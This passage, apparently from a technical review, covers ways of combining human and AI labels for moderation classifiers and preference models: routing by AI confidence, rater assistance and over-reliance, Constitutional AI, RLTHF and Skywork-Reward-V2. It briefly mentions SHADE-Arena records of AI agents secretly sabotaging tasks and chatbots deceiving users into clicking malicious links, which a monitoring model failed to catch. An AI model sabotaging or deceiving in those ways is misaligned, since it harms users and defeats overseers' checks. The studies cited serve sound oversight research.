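The method carries a risk similar to that of learning reliability and the classifier together. If the student is confident but wrong about what kind of item it has, it will pick a specialist whose label matches its own, and the filter will keep that label. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on image recognition, with specialists whose areas they had defined in advance. A moderation team could define such areas by language or type of harm, but items like coded threats are hard to classify because they don't appear to belong to any of these areas.

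### Why the most accurate labeller may not be the best teacher

On SciQ, OPT-1.3B was a less accurate labeller than GPT2-Large (69.9% compared with 71.7%), yet its student was more accurate (84.1% compared with 82.8%). The gap between the students is small and each result is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain it. But there is good reason to expect such reversals.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a labeller's value for training a model, called the student, depends only on the labelling errors that the student can learn. Their theory covers linear students, meaning that training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing the students trained on each kind of label. They measure error by squared loss, the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. A linear classifier trained with squared loss on top of a frozen language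 model meets these conditions, but ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model does not.

Take the simplest such student, a projection. It can represent only some patterns, and training gives it the closest match to its labels that those patterns allow. Let f be the truth and eⱼ the error of labeller j, so that the labels are f + eⱼ. Write Peⱼ for the part of the error that the student can represent, and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a × b over all items. If labeller j has weight wⱼ and the weights sum to 1, the student's squared error is

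R(w) = A + Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ ⟨Peⱼ, Peₖ⟩

A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels, because it may be unable to represent some of the truth. The double sum is the average squared size of the combined error that the student inherits, which excludes any error it cannot represent.

Suppose one labeller has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent, and another has a squared error of 9, of which the student can represent only 1. The student's error is A + 4 with the first labeller and A + 1 with the second, so the second is the better teacher despite having more than twice the error. An AI labeller's consistent false flags on border-control posts can therefore do more harm than a contractor's more numerous but random mistakes.

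The formula also shows that weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student beats its labels, happens when the student filters out more error than A. If the student could represent the truth exactly, A is zero and filtering out any error is a gain. Li and Cai credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024).

For other linear students, the formula has an extra term, because an error in the labels can cancel a bias in the training method. Suppose the true value is 1 and the student always predicts half the value of its labels. With correct labels it predicts 0.5, but with labels of 2 it predicts 1.

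### Two worlds that look the same

A developer cannot simply calculate these inherited errors, because they depend on the unknown truth. Li and Cai show with a small example that no amount of unlabelled data can replace that missing information.

Each item has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. There are two labellers:

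- labeller 1 gives 2u + z + v, from which the student learns 2u + z
- labeller 2 gives −2u + z − v, from which the student learns −2u + z

The truth is ½u + v in one possible world and −½u − v in the other. The items, labels and trained students are the same in both worlds, so the developer can't tell the worlds apart without correct labels.

Give labeller 1 a weight of w and labeller 2 a weight of 1 − w. The student then learns

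w × (2u + z) + (1 − w) × (−2u + z) = (4w − 2)u + z

In the first world, subtracting the truth leaves an error of (4w − 2.5)u + z − v. The three features are independent and their squares are always 1, so the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

(4w − 2.5)² + 1 + 1

This is smallest when 4w = 2.5, so the best weights are 5/8 for labeller 1 and 3/8 for labeller 2. In the second world, the error is (4w − 1.5)² + 2, and the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8.

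| Weights (labeller 1, labeller 2) | Student's error, first world | Student's error, second world |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8, 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8, 5/8 | 3 | 2 |

Without correct labels, equal weights are the safest choice because their loss is 0.25 in either world, while every other choice has a higher loss in at least one.

The same example shows how more accurate merged labels can produce a worse student. In the first world, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the most accurate merged labels, with a squared error of 1.45, compared with 1.56 for weights of 5/8 and 3/8. But they raise the student's error from 2 to 2.09. The extra weight on labeller 1 reduces the error in v but increases the error in u, and only u is available to the student as an input.

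### What expert labels settle

To compare two sets of weights, the developer needs only one quantity besides the students' predictions. This is the average product of the truth and the difference between those predictions. In the example, the two students' predictions differ by 4u, and the average of f × 4u is +2 in the first world and −2 in the second. The best weight for labeller 1 is ½ plus one-sixteenth of this average, which gives 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

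Experts can supply this average by labelling a random sample. With 64 error-free labels, the estimate's standard error is 0.5, so the estimate would almost certainly have the right sign and the weight would typically be off by about 0.03. In general, m labellers leave at most m − 1 such averages unknown, however large the student is. The running example has three labellers (an expert, a contractor and a model), so at most two averages would be unknown. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of expert labels.

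The developer may need different information to decide whether to use the student at all. In the first world, labeller 1 has a squared error of 3.25 and its student has 4.25, so the developer should use the labels directly. In the second, the labeller's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. Which is better depends on how the truth relates to v, the feature that the student cannot use. The average used to choose the weights does not measure that relationship.

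Li and Cai also estimate when weak labels stop being worth having. Expert labels alone have to pin down the whole task, while choosing weights takes only a few averages. But even the best mixture of weak labellers leaves some error behind, and more expert labels do not remove it. In their simplified model, choosing weights loses its advantage near

n = σ² × (d − k) ÷ R

expert labels. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the expert labels, d is roughly how many separate quantities the student must learn, k is the number of averages needed to choose the weights, and R is the error that the best mixture adds. With σ² = 1, d = 100, k = 2 and R = 0.2, the limit is 490 expert labels. This matches the general pattern that Mallen and Belrose found, in which weak labels helped most on small budgets and expert labels took over on large ones.

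All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, so it is still unknown how often accuracy fails to predict teaching value in real labellers. In an ensemble they constructed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. A developer can measure teaching value directly by training a separate student on each labeller's output and comparing the students on the same expert-labelled items.

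## Combining human and AI judgements item by item

Liu and Alahi's method sends each item to a specialist, whose area someone must define in advance. A simpler method, which needs only one AI model and a group of human raters, is to keep the AI's label where the AI is confident and ask the raters about the rest. This is a form of hybridisation, which means choosing or combining judgements that people and AI models make separately on the same item. Showing raters the AI's answer before they decide is assistance, and it changes the human labels themselves.

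### Routing by confidence

Confidence-based hybridisation has four steps:

1. Ask the AI the same question many times and take its most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer is the AI's confidence. If 31 of 50 samples call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 62%.
2. Calibrate the confidence on items with expert labels. Among answers with 62% confidence, 62% should be correct. If only 55% are, the developer replaces 62% with 55%. Platt scaling does this for all confidence levels at once by fitting an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression does it with a stepped line that never goes down.
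3. Compare human and AI accuracy at each level of confidence, and choose the threshold below which people do better.
4. Use the human label at or below the threshold and the AI's label above it.

Suppose people label a share s of the items, and that on those items they are right with probability h and the AI with probability a. Then

hybrid accuracy = AI accuracy + s × (h − a)

This formula does not include people's accuracy on the other items, so raters who are less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the labels if they are more accurate on the items sent to them.

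Routing is also a special case of the weighted vote. When only two labellers vote and they disagree, a weighted vote follows the one more likely to be right. Raters who are right 71% of the time outvote an AI that is 60% confident and lose to one that is 80% confident. The AI's weight changes from item to item, whereas the label models in earlier sections gave each labeller fixed error rates. The raters' accuracy may also vary by item, because an item that confuses the AI may confuse people too.

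### A gain from 280 fact-checks

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini chatbot had given to users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They sampled the model 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left an average of about 33 verdicts per sentence. Separately, 475 online workers rated the sentences without AI help, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The reference label was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

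The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%. Using human labels for every sentence where the AI's confidence was 62% or less raised accuracy to 89.3%. The middle column of the table can be derived from the other two.

| Labels | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| Human majority | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
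| Hybrid | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

The whole gain comes from the 280 low-confidence sentences. People labelled about 30 more of them correctly than the AI did, which raises accuracy across all 1,918 sentences by 1.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but people need to label only 15% of the sentences. Even perfect human labels on those 280 would raise accuracy only to 93.5%, because the AI also made about 125 mistakes on the sentences it was confident about, and nobody reviews those.

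Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%. The reference labels may also favour the human raters, because people produced those labels too, and the two groups may share habits such as how strictly they read a loosely worded sentence.

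The human labels were cautious, in the sense used in the earlier section on merging, because Jain and colleagues counted ties and the ratings "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate". They report overall accuracy without separate error rates for accurate and inaccurate sentences, so it is unclear whether the hybrid labels caught more false statements or wrongly rejected fewer true ones.

### The ceiling of a perfect router

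How much could better routing achieve? Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, answer this with two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items on which only the human label is right. The risk, R, is the share on which only the AI's label is right. A perfect router would pick the correct label whenever either source had it, so

accuracy of a perfect router = AI accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + R

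Routing therefore improves on the accuracy of the better source by the smaller of Ω and R. If two equally accurate sources fail on the same items, routing between them provides no improvement.

Shi and colleagues measured these shares on 3,957 items from eight data sets. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, whether a chatbot is lying and whether an answer about another culture is true. They looked for data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. Three people labelled each item, and the table compares their most common answer with that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

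| | Humans right | Humans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Sonnet's accuracy was 65.3% and the humans' was 62.5%. A perfect router, which would choose the better judgement for each item, would reach 78.0%, 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. The AI models also combined better with people than with each other. On held-out items, a perfect router could reach 78% to 79% by pairing either Sonnet or Gemini with people, but only 75% by pairing the two models. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, which fits the strong correlations that Kohli found among AI judges, while the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41.

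However, the ceiling is unrealistically high because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose every question had two possible answers and the developer replaced the human raters with coin flips. The coin would be right on half of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, so a perfect router between Sonnet and the coin would reach 82.7%. This is higher than the ceiling with real people, but no real router could predict when the coin would be right. Some of the 12.7% in the human case must also be lucky guesses, particularly in the data sets with yes-or-no questions. A real router can gain only from items where people had a reason to be right and something observable indicates that reason.

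### Tests on a wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried hybridisation on questions about science, logic, long stories, web searches and deceptive chatbots. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. They averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the winning answer and calibrated it with isotonic regression. Unlike Jain and colleagues, they set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another part of 952 questions.

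The AI alone scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid's advantage over the AI was four questions, three of them from the web-search data set. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy, almost the same ceiling as in the later study. But switching to the human label was much riskier than in that study. The AI was 19 points more accurate than people, which means that it alone was right on about 28% of items. Switching every item to the human label would therefore have introduced about three mistakes for each one it corrected. The fitted routers accordingly kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items.

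The human raters in Shi and colleagues' study were nearly as accurate as the AI, which should have made routing easier. The researchers tested four measures of the AI's confidence, including its stated confidence and its agreement across five samples, with and without calibration. A router could pick the source with the higher confidence, apply a threshold to the AI's confidence, or use both confidence scores in a statistical model that predicts whether each source is right. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with AI, the hybrid labels were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source.

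That average probably overstates how well a router chosen in advance would do, because for each combination Shi and colleagues took whichever router scored best on the test data. It may also make hybrids look less useful than they are, since a developer with a new kind of item may not know whether people or the AI will be more accurate, and a hybrid that comes close to the better one could still help.

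They also looked for signs of error inside a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained classifiers on its internal representations of finished answers, and in another test fine-tuned it to predict whether its own answers were right. These methods improved on the better single source for some data sets, but none did so consistently.

### Why routing worked for the fact-checks

Routing needs confidence scores that discriminate, meaning that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to hand to a human. AUC measures discrimination here as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no information.

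In the fact-checking study, the AI's accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. In Shi and colleagues' data, the AUC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which helps but leaves many mistakes among the confident answers. On Xu and colleagues' three deception data sets, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. One of these data sets, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents that may be secretly sabotaging their task. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of these records while its confidence stayed high. Calibration cannot fix this, because it rescales the scores without adding information about which answers are wrong.

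Even when low confidence identifies the AI's mistakes, human labels help only if people are more accurate than the AI on those items. Jain and colleagues' raters were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the human majority vote scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%. Most of these questions were hard for both the AI and the raters, who were not experts in subjects such as logic puzzles and graduate-level chemistry.

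The web-search questions were an exception. Of the 20 in this low-confidence group, people answered nine correctly and the AI six, which accounts for the hybrid's three extra correct answers. These questions are also the most similar to Jain and colleagues' fact-checks, since an ordinary person can often settle them with a search engine. The studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline figures. Hybridisation helped where the AI's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy and the raters had a practical way to find the answer.

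Differences in method also make the fact-checking result look stronger. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the test data, and their majority vote used 5.5 ratings per item, while the later studies mostly used three. The number of votes alone can change a comparison. In an early version of the data from Shi and colleagues, assistance appeared harmful partly because one data set had about seven unassisted answers per question and only three assisted ones. Shi and colleagues removed the extra answers before the final analysis.

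An item's content may be more useful than confidence for deciding whether to route it to people or to the AI. For the deceptive chatbots in Xu and colleagues' data, people noticed attempts to manipulate a user into giving away information, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. On the web-search questions, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single fact, whereas the AI was better at chaining several facts. A developer could send each kind of item to the source that handles it better.

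These patterns come from reading a small number of items after the results were known, so they could partly be coincidence. Shi and colleagues then had a language model route items by content, using the patterns as a guide. This router found more of the useful human corrections than one based on agreement among samples, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

### Showing raters the evidence or the verdict

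A developer can also try to improve the human labels by giving raters AI assistance. The main danger is over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues measure as a fall in raters' accuracy on items where the AI is wrong. Under-reliance occurs when raters still answer incorrectly even though the AI is right.

They compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a different group of raters for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of these groups. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other numbers in its row.

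| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled nearly all the benefit. Raters over-relied on the AI despite several warnings that it could be mistaken. Given only the search results and quotes, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, it may often have found useful evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, so raters who saw only the evidence could still reach the right answer.

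Other kinds of assistance that gave no single verdict were less useful. Showing raters raw search results, without the selected quotes, left accuracy about the same as no assistance. Showing them AI arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy also avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have ignored it.

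To build hybrid labels from the evidence-only format, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per sentence. The majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and the hybrid labels reached 91.3% accuracy overall. That is two percentage points above the hybrid with unassisted raters, but assistance may not explain the whole gain. This round was open to people who had taken part in the earlier ones, so many of the raters had already practised the task.

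### Practice and pay

Raters improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were individually right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The table shows the hybrid labels from each round, with the same threshold throughout.

| Human labels in the hybrid | Hybrid accuracy |
|---|---|
| First round, unassisted | 89.3% |
| Middle round, evidence only | 91.3% |
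| Last round, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Last round, evidence only | 90.5% |
| Last round, full AI output with confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence made almost no difference among experienced raters, and the full output lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The last round had fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier ones, so small differences between rounds mean little. The comparison within the last round is fairer, and it suggests that a labelling team should retest the assistance it gives raters as they improve.

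In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by being at least 80% accurate. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's verdict still followed it too often.

### Showing raters several possible answers

A list of candidate answers might encourage raters to compare them instead of accepting a single answer. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence questions, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

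Most of this gain came from questions the AI had already answered correctly, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that chance could explain. On those questions, 61% of answers followed an AI suggestion, and these were right less often (22%) than answers that differed from the suggestions (29%). Judging from the items, a hint helped when it was easy to check, for example because it pointed to a passage in a long story. A wrong hint did more damage on tedious problems, where raters could use it to avoid the work.

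Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, to make it harder to defer to the AI's top-ranked answer. They also tested subtask delegation, in which the AI splits a question into parts and leaves the uncertain ones to the rater. Sonnet provided the candidates and Gemini the subtasks. The table compares raters' majority labels with the answers of the model that assisted them. The "AI right" and "perfect router" columns follow from the paper's other figures.

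| Assistance | Overall | AI right | AI wrong | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

With subtask delegation, the human labels were slightly more accurate overall, by two points, but much less useful for correcting the AI. The highest accuracy a hybrid of human and AI labels could reach fell by five points. A developer who checked only the raters' overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance worked.

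When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the lie-detection data and 16% of the time in a data set about people's preferences between chatbot answers. The raters could not see which candidate was Sonnet's favourite, so the explanations may have made that answer more convincing.

The loss also appeared in safety labels. On detailed unsafe plans from SafeAgentBench, a data set about robots in the home, raters' sensitivity fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, but this would be a bad trade-off for a developer who considers a missed hazard much worse than a false flag.

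Shi and colleagues had no record of assigning raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results. The assistants could not search the web, although the models in the comparison could on two of the data sets, which may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy on web-search questions by 26 points. On a data set about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so the averages do not reflect how much the effects differed between tasks.

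Routing removed only some of the damage from assistance. It kept the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of the items. This eliminated most of the benefit of assistance on items the AI got right, since the hybrid would have been right on them anyway. On items the AI got wrong, the hybrid was still 7.2 points less accurate when raters were given candidate answers than when they were unassisted. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Raters who worked on subtasks reported higher confidence, so the router chose their labels more often.

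### Splitting a question into parts

Subtask delegation should reduce over-reliance if people work on the parts the AI cannot do. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini divided a question into about nine subtasks, answered them and flagged those with confidence below 80%. The rater had to answer the flagged subtasks and could change its answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

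The paper says that this improved human accuracy on the low-confidence questions, but its table shows the accuracy of the majority answer falling from 35.2% to 29.5%. The results depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Questions | Unassisted | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 20 | 45% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% |
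| Deceptive chatbots | 17 | 53% | 0% |

The groups are small, but the failure on deception has a clear cause. In one conversation, a chatbot posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously, so the combined answers could not show whether it was being deceptive.

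Subtasks worked better when each one was a separate fact that a rater could look up. The AI passed nearly half of the subtasks to people on the web-search questions but almost none on the story questions, so the improvement on the story questions came almost entirely from the AI's own answers.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent the failure on deception by having the AI state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered. But on the questions about other cultures, the AI had answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of the sessions it left none unanswered. Raters were mostly reviewing the AI's answers and had little independent work to do, which may be why their mistakes came to resemble the AI's.

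### AI critics and independent first judgements

An AI assistant can point out possible faults in an item instead of suggesting a label. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, writes critiques of AI-generated code for human reviewers. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved individual reviewers' performance, but reviewers working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Jain and colleagues also note a trade-off between how many problems a critic finds and how many it invents, so reviewers still have to check each criticism.

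Collecting the human label before anyone sees the AI's is another way to keep the two sources independent. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators decided whether short sentences revealed facts about the speaker, such as age group or diet. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the sentences on which the annotator and a language model disagreed. If doubt remained, the annotator's label stood. Gao and colleagues call this rule conservative in another sense of the word, since it protects the original label and favours neither category.

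They also used disagreement to choose which old labels to revisit. They had about 195,000 noisy labelled sentences, too many to label again, so they selected a few thousand, with about two disagreements between the model and the old labels for every agreement. This finds more mistakes than a random sample would, but it cannot find mistakes that the model shares with the old labels. They did not compare the procedure with one in which annotators saw the model's answer first, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

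### Hybrid labels as training data

Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues all measured the accuracy of the labels, but none of them trained a classifier on the hybrid labels. Their three studies therefore do not show whether a gain of one or two points in label accuracy would produce a better classifier.

In the fact-checking task, the AI's labels contained about 236 mistakes, 111 on low-confidence sentences and 125 on the others. Hybridisation replaced the 111 with about 80 human mistakes and left the 125 unchanged. If the human mistakes are fairly random, the benefit in training could be larger than 1.6 points. The AI repeats its confident mistakes in most of its samples, so a classifier trained on the merged labels is more likely to copy those.

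Li and Cai proved that the accuracy of labels can be a poor guide to how well a classifier learns from them. A developer would therefore have to train the same classifier separately on the AI, human and hybrid labels to find out which set works best.

Experts should also check some items that the router never sends to people. At the error rate in the fact-checking study, a random sample of 200 confident AI labels would contain about 15 mistakes. If several mistakes involved the same topic or phrasing, the developer could send all such items to human raters, however confident the AI was.

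## Preference models and safety classifiers trained partly on AI labels

The hybridisation studies measured only label accuracy. Other developers have trained models on data labelled partly by people and partly by AI, and some have published how they divided the labelling.

### Labelling which answer is better

Much of this data consists of comparisons, in which a labeller sees a question with two answers and marks the better one. A preference model, also called a reward model, is a classifier that learns from these comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It usually gives each answer a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

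P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If the order of the answers is random, "A is better" and "B is better" are equally common, and a labeller who ignores the order has the same error rate, e, for both. The formula for learned probabilities becomes e + (1 − 2e)η, where η is now the true probability that A is better. The output is 50% exactly when η is 50%, so random mistakes shrink the gap between the scores but don't change which answer scores higher. With an error rate of 25%, the model learns a probability of 75% for an obvious preference, which is a score difference of only 1.1. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because if labellers favour long answers, the preference model does too, and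 the chatbot learns to write at length.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and on AI labels, in place of human ones, for harmlessness. In the group's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, so the chatbot learned to say that it couldn't answer.

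The new method had five steps:

1. Take a chatbot trained only to be helpful and give it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.
2. Have it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Fine-tune a new model on the rewritten answers and some ordinary helpful ones.
3. Have the new model write two answers to each harmful prompt.
4. Show both answers to another language model, the feedback model, with a randomly chosen principle for comparing them. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" become a soft label.
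5. Train one preference model on the AI comparisons and the human ones together, and use it to train the chatbot.

The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so 57% of its labels came from AI. Either AI or humans labelled each comparison, depending on its subject, so there were no votes to merge. The model was trained on both sets to produce a single score, so how it balances helpfulness and harmlessness may depend on the number of training comparisons of each kind.

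Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually committed to one option and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. The chatbot then learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a range of 20% to 80%. A label of 97% then becomes 60%, which still favours the same answer but reduces the score difference that fits it from 3.5 to 0.4. On average, training on the 60% label is the same as training on a hard label that is flipped 40% of the time.

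Crowdworkers compared answers from the resulting chatbots and earlier ones more than 18,000 times. The chatbots trained with AI labels were less harmful than equally helpful ones trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the instructions also differed. When the human harmlessness labels were collected, workers simply chose the less harmful answer, which favoured evasion. In the new tests, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and some of the principles discouraged overreaction. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than AI labelling. Bai and colleagues also deliberately left out human harmlessness labels, so the experiment does not show whether combining them with AI labels would have worked better still.

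### Generating labels from a written policy

The principles in Constitutional AI are a labelling policy that a developer can edit. When some chatbots became too harsh or accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote principles to discourage such answers, and the chatbots' behaviour seemed to improve. Changing the policy behind human labels requires collecting the comparisons again.

Drawing a different principle for each comparison also made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout. A mistake that depends on the wording of one principle affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. But the same feedback model applies all 16 principles, so other mistakes can affect every label. Rewording the question likewise did little to make the AI judges in Kohli's panels more independent.

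A short policy is easier to inspect than thousands of votes, but it can still be a bad one. Bai and colleagues chose their principles fairly ad hoc for research and thought a wider group of people should revise them before real use.

### Sending the likely mistakes to people

A preference model can also help find wrong AI labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a preference model on those labels. For each pair, they then subtracted the model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o chose. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's labels, and a negative one means that it does not.

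The method keeps the labels with large positive differences and reverses those with strongly negative ones. People label pairs starting from where the reversed group ends. The next preference model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that fit best. Many uncertain pairs are left out. The cycle then repeats.

The table shows how often an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred a chatbot trained on each set of labels to the same chatbot before preference training.

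| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled 6% of the conversations in the second row and 7% of the summaries in the third. Choosing those pairs carefully made the combined labels better than human or AI labels alone. The researchers say their method beat human labelling because it removed noisy human labels. The AI judge's preferences may also be closer to GPT-4o's than to people's, which would favour the combined labels.

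The 6% figure understates how much checking the method needs. The researchers ran the cycle on a quarter of the data, where people labelled about 24% of the conversations, and the final preference model labelled the other three quarters.

The method can also miss consistent labelling errors. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer in one kind of conversation, the preference model learns this as part of the pattern and gives the wrong labels large positive differences, so nobody checks them. The method may also reverse an unusual but legitimate preference without anyone reviewing it.

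### Using human labels to guide AI labellers

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Skywork AI used human labels mainly as examples for AI labellers. It gathered 40 million existing comparisons, most of them between AI-written answers, and selected 26 million for training. Fewer than 500,000 comparisons went through full human verification. The project collected 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week for about nine months, which suggests the number fully verified may be nearer 100,000.

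The first stage built up about a million comparisons over eight rounds:

1. People verify some comparisons, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves. These are the "gold" labels.
2. A preference model trains on AI labels, called "silver" labels, and is tested on the gold ones.
3. For each gold comparison, the system retrieves similar ones whose original labels nobody has verified yet. It retrieves up to eight if the model got the gold comparison wrong, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right answer. At 60% confidence it retrieves up to four, and at 90% only one.
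4. Several LLMs label the retrieved comparisons, with similar gold examples in the prompt, and the system combines their repeated votes into new silver labels.

The second stage was fully automated. If the preference model agreed with a comparison's original label, the system kept the label. Otherwise, the LLMs labelled the comparison again. The system also used a second preference model, trained only on gold labels. It kept an original label if this model and either the first model or the LLMs agreed with it. These rules greatly reduce the amount of labelling, but an error in the original label can go undetected if the models make the same error. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

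Liu and colleagues measured the value of human work in the first round, using average scores on tests of preference models. Filtering the data with LLMs alone added 0.1 points. Human curation raised the score by 2.3 points, and retrieved gold examples were worth another 0.9. How people worked mattered too:

| Human curation in the first round | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People see only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
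| They also see AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| They also follow the full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 |

The same annotators used all three methods but labelled a different set of comparisons with each. Models trained on those sets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be due to chance. The gain from the full protocol is much larger. The researchers report a similar pattern in how often each method reproduced the gold labels.

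| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

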